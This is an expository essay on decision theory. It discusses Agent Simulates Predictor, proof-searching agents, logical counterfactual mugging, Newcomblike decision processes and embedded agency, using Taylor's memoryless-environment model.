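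The fixed boundary has an advantage here. Schwarz wonders why functional decision theory has the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood, when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. This supposition is contingent, since some possible agents do choose that act. Taylor's ex ante utility, $V_\pi(s_0)$, works in much this way, because we use it to compare how agents with different policies would do in the same environment. The comparison makes sense only if replacing one agent with another changes nothing except what the real agent and the marked copies do.

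### Agent Simulates Predictor

That condition fails in a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, which Drescher proposed in April 2010, according to *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The boxes and payoffs are those of the opaque Newcomb problem, but the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can run its entire program. The predictor cannot simulate her, so it relies on a general understanding of her decision theory and of how much she can compute.

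Suppose the agent uses Dai's kind of UDT. Before choosing, she runs the predictor's program and finds out what it predicted. She is then certain of the prediction whichever act she considers, so taking both boxes is worth \$1,000 more. The predictor can follow this argument without running her program. It concludes that she will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. She correctly calculates that it is empty, takes both boxes and gets \$1,000. An agent with a simpler rule, whom the predictor could see would take one box, would have received \$1,000,000.

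Greater predictive power can be a disadvantage in bargaining too. Suppose two players each write down a number of dollars, and each receives what they wrote if the numbers add up to 10 or less. Otherwise, both get nothing. If one player knows that the other can predict her choice, she writes 9, and the predictor's best reply is to write 1.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a version of Drescher's problem in which the predictor and the agent are both programs that search for proofs. One searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA proves nothing false about numbers. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and leaves the box empty if it finds none. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads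 to \$1,001,000, then to \$1,000,000, and so on through the smaller payoffs. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

Suppose the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to some large length $N$, while the predictor can search for proofs in PA of any length. ZFC has a short proof that she takes one box if and only if PA proves that she does. She can therefore prove that taking one box leads to \$1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, she finds no proof that either act leads to \$1,001,000, so she takes one box. The predictor finds a proof of this in PA and fills the opaque box.

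If the two systems are exchanged, the predictor uses ZFC with the length limit, and the agent searches PA without one. She can reproduce the predictor's entire search, so PA proves what is in the box. If it is full, she proves that taking both boxes leads to \$1,001,000, and if it is empty, she proves that taking both leads to \$1,000. Either way she takes both. ZFC has a short proof of that, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

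A commenter on the post points out that the agent in the second version has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could argue that she is right to take both boxes, since she has no grounds for trusting the predictor. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box yields nothing and cannot prove that it yields \$1,000,000.

### Where the copy could go

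To write Drescher's problem as a memoryless environment, we have to decide where the agent's policy acts. If it acts only in the real choice, the box is full with some fixed probability, and taking both boxes is best. But then a simple one-boxer has the same chance of a full box as everybody else, although Drescher's predictor would have filled it for her.

One could instead put a copy inside the predictor and leave out the agent's calculation. The best policy is then to take one box, and the causal test gives the same answer. But this is just the ordinary Newcomb problem. It leaves out the source of the difficulty, which is that the agent knows the prediction before she chooses.

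To include that knowledge, one could add two observations, "I calculate that the box is full" and "I calculate that it is empty". The problem with transparent boxes is similar, except that there the predictor can simply show the copy a full box that might not exist. A copy that correctly calculates the prediction gets the predictor's real output, which depends on what the copy does next, but in Taylor's definition the observation $m(s)$ belongs to the state and comes before the action. If the copy observes "full" and then takes both boxes, its correct calculation will have given the wrong answer. The predictor also couldn't run such a copy, since the copy would have to run the predictor, which would have to run the copy, and so on without end.

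Suppose, then, that the copy chooses before doing the calculation and the real agent chooses after, so they have different observations. The best policy is to take one box before calculating and both boxes after, which earns \$1,001,000. As in the green-light case, the predictor is wrong about the real agent because it based its prediction on a copy in a different situation. This differs from Drescher's problem, in which the predictor does not make that mistake.

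No memoryless environment can reproduce the proof-searching version, however many copies of the agent it uses and wherever it places them. Every copy acts on the agent's policy alone, so the chance of a full box can depend only on that policy. In the proof-searching version, it depends on her program. Suppose two programs both take one box, the first at once and the second only after a calculation so long that no proof of its choice is shorter than $N$. Their policies are identical, but the predictor fills the box only for the first.

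Slepnev said that his game trees could not capture Agent Simulates Predictor at all, because uncertainty about logical facts is the whole point of the problem. Taylor also said she did not know how to extend her analysis to it. Her agent's policy is a table of probabilities that takes no time to consult, and nothing in the model distinguishes an agent who has worked out a consequence from one who has not.

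### A coin settled by calculation

The same assumption causes trouble in counterfactual mugging if a calculation replaces the coin. Suppose the millionth digit of pi is used instead, with even counting as tails and odd as heads, and the payments stay the same. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses an agent who must settle how she will decide before she can calculate the digit, but who can calculate it once she is asked to pay.

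Let $q$ be the probability of the transition from the start to the real request. An agent who pays with probability $p$ has an ex ante utility of

$$V_\pi(s_0)=-100\,q\,p+10{,}000\,(1-q)\,p.$$

| Value of $q$ | What it describes | Ex ante utility | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | The agent before calculating | $4{,}950p$ | Pay |
| 1 | The digit, if it is even | $-100p$ | Refuse |
| 0 | The digit, if it is odd | $10{,}000p$ | Pay |

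For an ordinary coin, 1/2 is a fact about the coin, and over many runs about half would lead to each state. The millionth digit of pi is the same in every run, so one of the two states can never occur. A visit count of 1/2 for each state therefore reflects only that the agent hasn't calculated the digit, not a frequency. Once she calculates it, each count becomes 0 or 1, but Taylor's model can't represent this change because it has a single transition function for the whole process. An agent who knew every consequence of what she knew would never have used 1/2.

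One commenter on the post noted that no consistent assignment of probabilities can make the axioms of arithmetic certain and also give the digit a 50 per cent chance of being odd. Another replied that the assignment is consistent with what someone knows before working out the digit. That is a fair description of a person's state of mind, but ordinary probability theory does not represent it because, as *Embedded Agency* observes, a probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth.

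If the predictor chooses at random which digit to use, the transitions are chance events with real frequencies again, because about half the digits are even. But after choosing an odd digit, the predictor has to tell the copy that the digit is even. If the copy can calculate the digit, it finds that the digit is odd and concludes that it is in a simulation, as it could from the wrong typeface in the version with a flawed simulation. The best policy is then to pay when the digit is odd and refuse when it is even. This is worth \$5,000 on average, compared with \$4,950 for always paying, and the real agent never loses anything.

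The problem stays difficult only if the copy checks an odd digit and finds it even. A commenter argued that this makes the problem ill-defined, because the predictor must ask what the agent would do after verifying something false. Perhaps the predictor could tamper with the copy's calculation, in which case Taylor's model works again. "I have calculated that the digit is even" becomes one observation shared by two states, and the agent pays because she may be the copy. But she then has to doubt her own arithmetic, which she also used to work out that paying was the better policy.

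Another suggestion was to decide the impossible case by the length of proofs. The predictor would count the agent as a payer if "if the digit is even, she pays" had a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, she refuses". Someone objected that the digit's value might have a very short proof, so that the agent could not arrange a shorter proof about her conduct, and asked why she should be penalised for that.

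The strongest reason for paying comes from considering how to design another agent. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an AI that cannot calculate the digit has to write a program that can calculate it and will face the request. By deciding whether the program will pay, the AI accepts or refuses a bet that wins \$10,000 if the digit is odd and loses \$100 if it is even. An AI that considers the two equally likely will write a program that pays. If the AI wants to act as it would have its successor act, it must pay even when the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a "stupid" agent that cannot calculate the result should pay and a "smart" one that finds it obvious should refuse, but the stupid agent would want to write a smart one that pays.

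This argument assumes that the successor makes a single yes-or-no choice. If the simulated successor could calculate correctly, the AI would do better to write a program that pays only when the digit is odd. The argument therefore also depends on what the predictor does to the simulated successor's arithmetic.

One compromise is for the agent to choose a policy after limited thought and then follow it, whatever she calculates later. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* applies this approach to both logical coins and Agent Simulates Predictor. If she fixes her policy early enough, she has not yet worked out the digit, so paying still looks worthwhile. But she then relies on cruder beliefs, and the post acknowledges that the approach gives no guidance about when to choose. Taylor's start state raises a similar question about which point of view should count, though it concerns what the agent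 has observed rather than how long she has thought.

### Making the world depend on the policy

A model can also leave out copies of the agent and let the world respond directly to her policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), call such a model a Newcomblike decision process. It has states and actions, and its transition probabilities and rewards may depend on the agent's policy as well as her action. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If other drivers know that cars of its type never take risks, they will cut in front of it more often. The drivers respond to the car's general policy without running a copy of its software.

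In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box is worth 5 and the opaque one 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the opaque box is full with probability $p$. One box is therefore worth $10p$ on average and two boxes are worth $5+10p$. The expected reward of the policy is

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p,$$

so the best policy is to always take one box.

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn a value for each action by trial and error and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected reward, given that policy. This test is causal, since only the real agent's act counts. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one for every $p$, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both, which earns 5.

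They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate in the limit, the limiting policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. For several standard learning rules, the estimates become accurate if the process is continuous in the policy, the learning rates are suitable and the learner never stops exploring. A learner that meets these conditions therefore cannot converge to taking one box. A learner that explores too little may have accurate estimates only for the actions it keeps using. The theorem then guarantees only that those actions have equal value, which is true of every deterministic policy, including always taking one box.

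Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may never converge to one. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot converge to that. Learners that choose each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of its estimated value often do better. In a version where Death sometimes spares the man in Aleppo, the best policy is to go there with probability $2/3$, and in simulations these learners usually found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely never converge. Its only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, but when a learner gets close to this policy, further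 learning moves it away again.

The slope of the expected reward shows the difference from Taylor's model most clearly. In Newcomb's problem, the slope is 5 because moving probability from two boxes to one loses 5 in the real choice and gains 10 by making the opaque box more likely to be full. Strong ratifiability counts only the loss. Taylor's model assigns the gain to a copy, so an agent who is unsure which instance she is takes both into account.

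The same effect occurs in the absent-minded driver problem. One can write it as a Newcomblike decision process with a single decision at the first exit, and treat what happens at the second as the world's response to the driver's policy. Continuing is then worth $4-3p$ and leaving is worth $0$, so he should always continue.

| Problem | Best policy | Passes the causal test with copies | Strongly ratifiable without copies |
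|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (10 and 5) | One box, worth 10 | One box, worth 10 | Two boxes, worth 5 |
| Death in Damascus (10 for surviving) | Each city half the time, worth 5 | The same | The same |
| Absent-minded driver | Continue with probability 2/3, worth 1.33 | The same | Always continue, worth 1 |

Death in Damascus is an exception because the second part of the slope is zero at the best policy. There, the man visits both cities equally often, and a small change in his policy makes one city more dangerous and the other safer by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

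A Newcomblike decision process is easier to write down than a model with copies, because the modeller needs to know only how the world responds to each policy and doesn't have to find a suitable set of simulations. It can also include responses that no set of simulations would reproduce. However, its optimal policy may fail the causal test, which the optimal policy in a model with copies always passes. Cooper and colleagues' weighted credences recover the missing part of the slope without simulations, but they are hard to interpret as beliefs.

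The two approaches are closer when the predictor works by sampling. Bell and colleagues defend their continuity assumption by noting that even someone with an agent's source code may be unable to extract its exact action probabilities, but can estimate them by running the code repeatedly. Each run is a copy in Taylor's sense. Bell and colleagues leave problems with imperfect memory and partial observation to future work, a direction they find appealing because these problems are so closely related to Newcomb's problem.

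However, replacing copies with dependence on the policy does not solve Agent Simulates Predictor. The two one-boxing programs that have the same policy but different box contents are as much of an obstacle here as in Taylor's model. The world would have to depend on the agent's program, and we would then need to specify what the agent knows about her own program when she chooses.

### An agent inside the world it models

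*Embedded Agency* more broadly criticizes models that separate an agent from its environment. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the real world. Alexei is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than that world and made of the same material. Taylor's agent resembles Alexei, except that the game uses the agent's policy in several places.

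According to the paper, asking which agent would do best in a problem already divides the world into an agent and a world with a hole for her, "which is most of the work". A memoryless environment has a hole for the real agent and one for each copy. The agent herself has to work out what would happen if she acted differently, which she cannot observe from inside.

The paper's example is an agent who can take \$5 or \$10 and knows her own source code. She searches for proofs about what each act would lead to. Suppose that she would take the \$5 if she proved the statement "taking \$5 leads to \$5, and taking \$10 leads to \$0". The statement would then be true, since anything follows from the false claim that she takes the \$10. She can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement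 itself. Given enough time, she finds the proof and takes the \$5.

This cannot happen in Taylor's model, because the transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the result of every act in every state, including acts that the agent never performs. The modeller specifies in $T$ that taking the \$10 leads to \$10. Because the modeller supplies $T$, the model does not show how an agent who is part of the world could arrive at such a function.

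The boundary also excludes the physical effects of deciding. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat, where some actions require more computation than others. A model that represents her action as a single unit and ignores her transistors may leave out the damage done by thinking. One could add "think for longer" as an action that raises the temperature, but running the policy that chooses this action would still have no physical effect in the model. Soares and Fallenstein add that the boundary becomes hard to draw if an agent spreads herself across several machines.

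Defenders of simple models can accept all of this. *Embedded Agency* compares its authors to a theorist whose abstract model is too demanding for any computer to run but is meant to explain something that will also matter in systems people can run. However, the paper adds that a model can leave out the thing one wants to understand, and says that embedded agents face different kinds of problems from those that idealised agents solve.

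Slepnev gave a more modest defence of his game trees. He found it instructive to see which problems for UDT fit the trees and which need something more. This defence applies equally well to Taylor's environments. Sorting problems this way separates puzzles about memory and copies, which ordinary probability can handle, from puzzles about what an agent has not yet worked out.

The model does not do this sorting automatically, however. If someone writes Agent Simulates Predictor as an ordinary Newcomb problem, they will get a definite answer, to take one box, and the calculation will not show that they have left out the agent's knowledge of the prediction.
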